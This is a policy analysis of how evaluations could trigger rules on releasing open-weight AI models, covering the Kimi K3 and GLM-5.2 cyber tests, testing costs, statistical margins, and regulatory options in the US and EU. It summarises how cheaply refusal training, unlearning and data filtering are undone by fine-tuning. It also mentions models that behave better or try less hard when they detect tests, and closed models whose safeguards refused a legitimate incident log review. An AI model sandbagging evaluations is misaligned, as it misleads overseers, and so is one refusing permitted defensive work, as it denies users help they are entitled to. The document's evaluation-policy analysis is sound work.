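Government evaluators already test the leading open-weight models, although no law yet makes a model's release depend on the results. Their published work shows how long testing takes, roughly what it costs, and how precise the scores are.

### One model's path to release

Moonshot opened access to a hosted version of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. For those 11 days, outsiders could use the model but not download it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within the national standards agency, used the time to test the model's hacking skills. They published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the deadline for the weights.

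One of the two tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight hacking model a month earlier. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. K3 never achieved it, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

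The other test is a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They added that the simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms.

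Whether a trigger would have covered K3 therefore depends on the trigger's wording. A threshold that required matching the best closed models would have missed K3, while one that required completing a network attack without human help would have caught it, based on a single run. Using general rankings would have produced a different result again. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

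Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. CAISI had much better access to GLM-5.2, since Z.AI published the weights on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, describes how evaluators downloaded the model, ran it on their own servers, and reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores to check that they had set it up correctly. By then, anyone could download the model. A trigger that works before release would have to require developers to give evaluators the weights before publishing them.

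Neither test was a worst-case evaluation. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training in place. This made little difference for hacking, because the model refused none of the ten exploit tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. For biology, CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so nobody could use the result to decide whether GLM-5.2 had crossed a biological capability threshold.

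### What the tests cost

Automated tests are cheap to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one attempt at the network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens, costs about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI makes ten attempts per model, so testing GLM-5.2 this way would cost about $460 at list prices. AISI also has 70 shorter tasks. On those that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task. At that rate, all 70 would cost about $430, though the harder ones probably cost more.

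Those figures cover only the cost of using the model. Experts also have to build the simulated networks, and someone has to check what the model did and why it failed. A worst-case evaluation adds the cost of retraining the model as an attacker would. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. No published figure covers the full cost of a government evaluation.

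Staff time is probably the tighter limit. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release. If a full evaluation occupied one team for three weeks, testing 1,000 models a year would take about 58 teams, and testing 50 would take three. An automated screening test costing around $1,000 could clear models far below the threshold, so evaluators could spend their time on the rest. Someone would still have to investigate any suspiciously poor score, like DeepSeek-R1's.

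### Scores near the line

Suppose a rule covers any model that can answer at least half the questions in a hazardous domain, and a model gets 46 out of 100. A score from a limited set of questions is only an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind. For a proportion p measured on n independent questions, the usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.46 and n = 100, the margin is about ten points, so the model's true ability could be on either side of the line. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and getting it down to two points would take about 2,400. Applied to the K3 results, the same reasoning (with an exact method that suits small samples) gives very wide intervals:

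| Result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 46 of 100 questions | 46% | 36% to 56% |
| 184 of 400 questions | 46% | 41% to 51% |
| K3 completes the network attack in 1 of 10 attempts | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| K3 achieves arbitrary code execution on 0 of 41 flaws | 0% | 0% to 9% |

The last row matters most for public weights, because an attacker who can keep trying new targets may be satisfied with a success rate of a few per cent, and 41 failures don't rule out a rate that low.

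A safety margin deals with much of this. The rule could cover a model unless the top of its confidence interval is below the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a model would be exempt only if it scored about 40% or less on a 100-question test, or about 45% or less on a 400-question test. A developer that believed its model was harmless could pay for a longer test. But good questions about serious hazards are scarce, and only eight of AISI's 70 short tasks are at expert level.

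More questions also won't remove differences between test setups. CAISI's July report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment two weeks later gave 24%, a difference of nearly three standard errors, and neither publication explains it. CAISI also says its scores on a common programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and token budgets. A statute or its technical annex would have to specify these details, or two honest laboratories could put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold.

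### Tests that miss the hazard

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview show how much a saturated benchmark, on which every strong model gets nearly full marks, can hide:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
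| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

A regulator who looked only at the first two rows would conclude that the models were about equally capable.

Many familiar benchmarks also include few questions about the hazards that a durability requirement is meant to address. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, first checked against human experts on a sample of 597 questions, to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to consider. Only 31 questions tested offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency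 to make things up.

The total is inflated because the 115,700 questions attributed to MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, include nearly 100,000 practice questions that come with it. Still, 31 and 17 are tiny numbers whatever the total. Prandi and colleagues also left out tests built for a particular hazard, such as AISI's. Their finding is therefore a reason for regulators not to rely on the scores that developers usually advertise, but it doesn't show that better tests are unavailable.

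One remedy is a shared set of hazard tests that outsiders can inspect. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks into the Code's four categories of systemic risk and ran them on 18 models. Developers may have trained on the published questions, so the final scores use only reworded versions and simulated work situations. Scoring each item by the model's worst response lowered safety scores by 14 to 37 points. Part of that drop is automatic, because the lowest of several varying results is always below their average. In a blind check, about one in six of the altered items no longer tested the same harm.

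The combined score would need changing before it could serve as a trigger for open weights. Emmerson and colleagues calculate it as:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s measures how safely the model behaves, c is its general capability, and w sets how much capability affects the score. A well-behaved but capable model with s = 90 and c = 60 scores 90 when w is 0, 60 when w is 0.5, and 40 when w is 1. Tampering can remove the good behaviour, so only w = 1 makes sense for public weights, and the score is then just an inverted index of general capability. The shared code and test items are more useful for this purpose than the score.

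Private tests remain a useful check on developers' own claims. Z.AI described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the scoring rules and some sample questions, while keeping the live questions secret and replacing them regularly.

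### Why a pass can expire

An evaluation measures what evaluators could get out of a model by a certain date, and they can easily miss capabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.AI that only specifies the layout of the answer. AISI says that its results probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. People will keep finding better prompts, tools and training methods for as long as the weights are useful to them.

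Because nobody can recall weights once they are published, the safety margin has to cover progress made after the test as well as noise in the test itself. Nobody knows how large the margin should be, but if one prompt can move a score by several points, the margin has to be greater than zero.

Two other problems can lower evaluation results. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and such a model may behave better or try less hard when tested. Developers also have little reason to look for an ability that would delay their own release. When Z.AI released GLM-5.2, it published results for coding but none for hacking, though CAISI found that the model's cyber abilities were probably the best of any open-weight model at the time. Independent testing helps more with developers' incentives than with models' ability to detect tests.

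### Results that arrive after the money is spent

A developer can forecast compute before training, but it can't evaluate capabilities until there is a model to test. By then it has paid for the training run and probably announced a launch date. If the result is bad, the developer can still sell access to a hosted version. But if it wants to publish the weights of a safer model, and the best available protection is to filter the training data, it may have to train again from the beginning.

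Testing unfinished versions of a model gives earlier warning but is less accurate, because later training can make the model much more capable. American government officials instead encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Closed models might provide the missing notice. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February, and about as well on the simulated networks as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. With that lag, if a closed model crosses a hacking threshold in January, a regulator could expect an open-weight model to cross it between May and August.

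That would be enough time to agree on tests, recruit evaluators and fix vulnerable software, but hardly enough to pass a law. A developer that sets out to match a closed model already known to be over the threshold can assume before training begins that its own model will be covered, and filter the data accordingly. This partly solves the timing problem for developers who are following the frontier.

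The estimate is too rough to serve as a timetable. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across all its tests, while AISI put the same model five months behind on short cyber tasks. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one set of long hacking tasks at the end of 2025. Closed models solved some of those tasks in early 2026, and K3 did so by the summer. That is consistent with AISI's range, but Irregular also found that the best closed models were still clearly ahead on the hardest tests.

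Sudden jumps are even harder to project. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so a lag of four to seven months would have put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. In July, K3 was still far behind it. AISI warns that its estimate covers only hacking and doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump. The lag would also disappear if a frontier company published its weights. Regulators can use tests of closed models to decide when to prepare, but they would still have to test each open-weight model before release.

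### The American review and its exemption

A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created an evaluation-based trigger of sorts in the United States. It calls for classified tests of cyber ability and has the director of the National Security Agency decide, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence.

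The resulting framework reportedly covers only closed models. Axios adds that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, the other two criteria for coverage. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that the framework therefore seems to omit the releases that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Officials told the industry on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

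For closed models, the review may be less voluntary than it sounds. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI confirmed the request. This pressure works because a company can switch off a hosted model. For open weights, it would have to come before publication to have any effect.

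A developer that disagrees with the result has no public procedure for challenging it, and if the tests are classified, it may not be able to find out why its model failed. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, quoted by TechCentral.ie, complains that the country still lacks a "statutory, predictable process" for such evaluations. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review of any restriction, including those on open-weight models. A rule could settle many technical disputes before they reach court by having both sides first reproduce an agreed score, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and then letting a second laboratory repeat the disputed test.

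### Europe's powers and foreign developers

The European Commission has a firmer legal basis but too few staff. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fines it imposes. These powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, as Stan reports.

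Other public evaluators could share the work. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an AI security institute, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute*. The K3 assessment shows that two governments can test a model together at short notice. American secrecy might hinder further cooperation. Conner lists as an open question whether the US framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Private evaluators such as Irregular and FAR.AI add capacity, but a company that pays for its own evaluation can choose a lenient evaluator, so the regulator should probably choose instead.

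Foreign developers are the hardest to reach. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the voluntary review was "never going to be the right tool" for K3 or Qwen, since it depends on companies wanting the American government's goodwill. The EU can threaten a Chinese developer's sales there, but this matters only if the developer has some. Neither the United States nor the EU can stop people from downloading the weights from a server elsewhere. Hedlin hopes that the United States and China will eventually agree on common standards, and argues that this would be easier if American companies also had frontier open-weight models that the standards would cover.

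Until then, a delay between hosted access and the release of the weights is the most useful thing to ask of a foreign developer. Moonshot voluntarily left 11 days, and the two institutes needed seven of them for a partial test. A 30-day gap, the maximum in the American review, would have been long enough for the tests CAISI ran on GLM-5.2, but probably not for a thorough attempt to retrain the model as an attacker would.

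## Combining the triggers and deciding what they require

A rule can use training compute to choose which models to evaluate, then use the evaluation results to decide which developers must prove that their safeguards are durable. Heim and Koessler recommended much the same division.

### Compute first, then evaluation

A two-stage rule for open weights could work like this:

1. The developer estimates the model's training compute. If the total is below the compute threshold, it can publish the weights without further checks.
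2. If the total is above the threshold, the developer gives evaluators the finished model before publishing it, along with a version without safeguards if one exists.
3. The evaluators measure what the model could do in an attacker's hands. If the result is below the capability threshold, the developer can publish.
4. If the result is above the capability threshold, the developer must show that the safeguards withstand a stated set of attacks, up to a stated budget.

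The durability requirement applies only to models that cross both the compute threshold and the evaluation threshold. The compute threshold can be low because the evaluation can exempt harmless models. A compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP would require evaluations of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and gpt-oss-120b.

The regulator can designate some dangerous models below the threshold, but only if it knows about them. To help it find them, the law could require anyone planning to publish a model trained on listed hazardous data, such as the sequences of viruses that infect humans, to notify the regulator a month in advance.

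### Thresholds on the developer's size

Some proposals also look at how large the developer is. Anthropic (2026) published an *Advanced AI Framework* in June that would apply to a developer only if it meets both of these conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

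A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

Covered developers would test their models for four risks (biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), publish the results, and regularly engage an independent evaluator. This resembles the first three steps of the two-stage rule, but the framework has no durability requirement. One of its options would let the agency act when an evaluation finds that a developer's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. For open-weight models, "as deployed" would have to include tampered copies for this option to be much use. The agency could still stop the developer from deploying further models, but an order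 restricting access to a model whose weights are already public would achieve little.

The size condition spares startups, which answers much of David Sacks's complaint about a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would also leave out some important open-weight developers. Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek all built strong models with less than 10^25 FLOP. Their newer models may have used more, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether any of the three meets the revenue or spending test. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that one independent index ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world. The framework would probably also miss the Arc Institute, the non-profit behind Evo 2, and nearly every university.

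It would probably cover OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba, but Anthropic doesn't make clear whether a covered developer's smaller models, such as gpt-oss-120b, would need the same testing.

Anthropic has also loosened its size condition. Its July 2025 transparency proposal set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to PPC Land.

A developer's size, like the revenue test in the state laws, indicates who can afford to comply, not how much harm the developer's published weights could do. Lawmakers could instead use size to decide who pays for evaluations. Large developers would fund their own, and a public body would test small developers' models for free.

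### Five models under three rules

Five invented models show where the rules differ:

- **A large generalist**, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP to translate documents and answer customers, and harmless even after tampering.
- **A frontier model**, trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and dangerous in several fields.
- **A distilled model**, trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a stronger model's outputs and dangerous at hacking.
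- **A small biology model**, trained with 4 × 10^22 FLOP and dangerous once someone fine-tunes it on virus data.
- **A cheap derivative**, which a hobbyist makes by fine-tuning the distilled model on hacking data with 10^18 FLOP.

The compute-only rule uses the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The evaluation-only rule requires testing every published model, including derivatives. The two-stage rule requires testing models above 10^24 FLOP. For derivatives, both the compute-only and two-stage rules count only the compute used to modify the original model. The table assumes that evaluators are always right.

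| Model | Compute alone | Evaluation alone | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large generalist | False alarm | Cleared | Cleared |
| Frontier model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Distilled model | Miss | Covered | Covered |
| Small biology model | Miss | Covered | Miss |
| Cheap derivative | Miss | Covered | Miss |
| **Misses** | **3** | **0** | **2** |
| **False alarms** | **1** | **0** | **0** |
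| **Models evaluated** | **0** | **5** | **3** |

If the two-stage rule used 10^25 FLOP instead, it would miss the distilled model too, and its only advantage over a compute trigger alone would be clearing the generalist model. With Anthropic's size condition, it could also miss the frontier model if a small enough company had trained it.

Designation or a notice requirement could cover the biology model. The derivative matters less than it appears to in the table, because a good evaluation of the distilled model would already have included fine-tuning it on hacking data. If the developer then had to withhold the distilled model's weights, the hobbyist would have nothing to modify.

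The table leaves out errors and costs, so evaluation alone looks perfect. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 open-weight models released in a year are dangerous, and that an evaluation catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Suppose also that eight of the dangerous models and 50 of the harmless ones were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. In the last row below, designation adds the other two dangerous models and 20 harmless ones.

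| Rule | Evaluations | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate every model | 1,000 | 1 | about 50 |
| Two stages | 58 | about 3 | about 3 |
| Two stages with designation | 80 | 1 | about 4 |

Leaving aside the cost of the evaluations, the two-stage rule without designation causes more harm than evaluating every model if a miss is more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. With designation, it has the same number of misses as evaluating every model, with less than a tenth of the testing. These numbers are invented, and a regulator that designated the wrong models would do worse. But most of the benefit in this example depends on designation, so the regulator needs staff and good information to do it well.

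### How well safeguards survive tampering

Refusal training is easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, has not proved much harder to undo. Its developers often report that it withstands thousands of fine-tuning examples, but Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked such defences, even the best lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

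These safeguards fail partly because adding them by training a finished model tends to hide an ability without erasing it, and a little more training brings the ability back. Developers also tend to test a safeguard against a narrow set of attacks. One that withstands one fine-tuning method may fail under another, or when an attacker prunes the model or merges it with a different one.

Filtering the training data works better than post-training defences because the model never learns the material. *Deep Ignorance* describes models with 6.9 billion parameters that were trained without the 8–9% of documents containing several terms from a list related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the post-training defences in the same study withstood.

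That resistance is still cheap to overcome. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that one such attack would take about ten hours on an Nvidia H200 chip and cost about $50. The attacker would also need a suitable dataset, which could be harder to obtain than the money for the chip. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models could also answer questions from hazardous documents placed in the prompt, which requires no fine-tuning. None of the defences tested there withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such documents.

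Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Both the loss and the cost of reversing it grew with model size. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for $47 to $79, using less than half a percent of the original training compute. So the small biology model in the five-model comparison would probably fail a durability test, even if its developer had filtered the data carefully.

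The strongest recent training method adds a step to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, once every 50 steps, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did:

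| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The improvement with size is encouraging, and general performance hardly suffered, although the models got somewhat worse at biology. But the protection is tiny in absolute terms, since fine-tuning a model with about a billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, or roughly half a minute on an H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed. Nobody has shown whether the trend continues at frontier scale.

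The results also show that durability figures depend heavily on the test. Filtering lasted for 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* but about 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. The experiments differed in model size and subject, and *Deep Ignorance* scored answers to exam-style questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted text. A law that required safeguards to last for 300 million tokens would be nearly meaningless unless it also specified the test.

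Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but the cost is still low. If filtering also stopped protecting a model the size of Kimi K2 after about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, the attack would take about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or about $160 at $4 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed. The actual cost would be higher because a trillion-parameter model needs many chips at once, but a criminal group could easily afford several times that amount.

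*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that adds modules to a model and trains each one to hold a particular capability. Removing a module has roughly the same effect as filtering the training data, and the capability is harder to restore than after unlearning. A developer could publish the weights without the hazardous module and keep the full version for vetted users. Evaluators could also test the full version to measure the capability that the safeguard removes, which would otherwise require training a second, unfiltered model. But in tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, GRAM performed much like data filtering, so its durability is probably similar.

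### When no safeguard passes

If the law required safeguards to withstand an attack costing $10,000, none of the methods above would have passed at the sizes tested. Developers of covered models could not comply by working harder on durability, so the requirement would in effect ban them from publishing the weights.

That makes false alarms much worse. If a developer can comply, a false alarm means it pays for some unnecessary testing, but under a ban the public loses the model. In the earlier example, a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the rule should cover any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a ban makes a false alarm ten times as bad, that cutoff rises to about 9%. Very few models chosen by compute alone would be that likely to be dangerous, but a model that had failed a careful evaluation probably would be.

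Lawmakers could set the standard low enough for some safeguards to pass, perhaps at $50. Those safeguards might still deter a casual misuser who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model. But the same person could download a copy that someone else had stripped of them, so meeting the standard would provide very little protection.

### Consequences short of a ban

Graded consequences make the choice less stark. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiers in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe, and the green, yellow and red zones of Concordia AI and Z.AI follow a similar idea. A two-stage rule could use the evaluation result in this way:

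| Evaluation result | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Clearly below the capability threshold | Publish the weights |
| Too close to call | Offer hosted access and publish after further tests |
| Above it, in a field where defenders can prepare quickly | Give defenders early access, then publish after a set period |
| Above it, in a field where defence takes years | Keep the model hosted unless its safeguards pass the durability test |

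Passing a durability test would then be one way to qualify to publish a model's weights, which would give developers a reason to invest in better safeguards even while most safeguards fail.

Hosted access is the most practical intermediate step. Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping part of a model on the developer's servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct that part if it is small. Developers could instead publish an encrypted model that needs their help to run, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

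A head start for defenders works only if they use it in time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models defenders who get early access and need a random amount of time to put protections in place. Their head start is useful if they finish before capable attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With the exponential waiting times in Commey's model, the probability of that is:

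P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute model, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, which means attackers take about a year on average. If defenders need three months on average, μ is 4. A 30-day head start succeeds 27% of the time, and a six-month head start succeeds 74% of the time. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 81% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. The rates are illustrative, but they suggest that a month of early access is too short for much more than urgent repairs.

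### Marginal risk and the dispute of July 2026

Commey's model also makes a broader objection to capability triggers precise. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one, so its capability alone does not determine whether withholding it helps. If q is how useful the model is to a group and λ is the rate at which that group finds substitutes, an immediate release adds this much to the group's expected capability after t years:

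added capability = q × e^(−λt)

If a model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, Commey's baseline rates imply that after one year its release adds 39% of the model's value for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders, who find substitutes more slowly. This difference favours release. But an opportunistic attacker with almost no other way to get such a model gains nearly its full value, and there may be many such attackers. In Commey's wider comparison, each of four policies, ranging from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, was best under some assumptions.

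A capability threshold should therefore take into account what is already public. To keep small increases from adding up, a regulator could compare new models with those available on a fixed date, and change that date only after a review.

The question of who gains was central to a public dispute in July 2026, when American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The companies argued that open weights widen access, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need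 models as capable as the attackers'.

A recent incident supports them. When Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents that month, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to Uren, Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and reviewed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

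Anthropic replied on 27 July in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company said it had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. It wanted safety testing to be mandatory before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with weaker models exempt. Amodei doubted that wide access always favours defenders, because in biology an attacker might quickly turn widely available materials into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years.

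Both sides may be right about different fields. A defender can use an open model to find and fix a software flaw within days, so a short delay before publication may be enough in cybersecurity. The same delay would do much less against a new virus, which is a reason to set a lower threshold for biology.

Both sides also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that wider adoption of open models could increase chip sales for companies such as Nvidia, which signed the letter. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

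The two sides are closer on testing than their dispute suggests. The signatories favour rigorous evaluation, and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is compatible with a two-stage rule if a harm can be demonstrated in an evaluation, but if the harm has to happen first, protection would come too late for published weights. Neither side proposed a durability requirement. Amodei thought modular training might make open models safer, and wanted tests to check. He also said that testing would have to be global and include China to work.

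Waiting had official support in 2024, when, according to MAIAM, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended building the capacity to monitor models and act later. A two-stage rule fits that advice fairly well, because it restricts only models that evaluators have found dangerous. But open models have become much more capable since 2024, so the conclusion is less persuasive now.

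### Rewarding developers that pass

The law could also reward developers for releasing safe models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes protecting leading AI companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security threats. In return, companies that want this protection would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

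The offer of American antitrust protection would give companies a reason to submit models that they might otherwise keep closed, without requiring a fixed compute threshold. But a release schedule would put pressure on evaluators to pass a model on time. The offer would also give no incentive to developers that don't need the protection, including most of those that now lead in open weights. It could add safer models to the market, but keeping dangerous ones out would still require a mandatory rule.

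### Free-speech limits in the United States

An American law that required approval before publishing model weights could be challenged under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking speech before it occurs. Whether model weights count as speech is unsettled.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment generally doesn't protect the distribution of model weights. People who disagree often cite a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls on encryption software. An appeals court held that source code was protected because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. The court later withdrew that opinion, and the government settled, but other courts followed the opinion's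 reasoning. Rozenshtein replies that weights are billions of numbers that even experts can't read, and that they mostly serve as instructions to a machine. He allows for exceptions, such as publishing weights as a protest.

Another writer in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. If courts agreed, they would uphold a restriction only if it was narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the middle position that some laws about weights could be unconstitutional but many would not be.

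The two triggers have different weaknesses in court. A compute threshold doesn't depend on what a model outputs, which helps the government, but it could restrict many harmless models. An evaluation restricts fewer models but does depend on their outputs, so a court might treat it as regulating content. The two-stage rule at least lets the government show that it restricted a model only after finding a specific danger.

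*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case: a quick decision, prompt court review, and the burden of proof on the censor. For open weights, these would require published criteria and a fixed deadline for the evaluation. The government, not the developer, would also have to show that a model was dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with withholding a model whenever evaluators can't rule out a danger.

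Free speech may not be the only constitutional obstacle. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. The requirements would be more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress wrote the triggers and their consequences into the statute than if it left an agency to infer them from a general power over AI safety.
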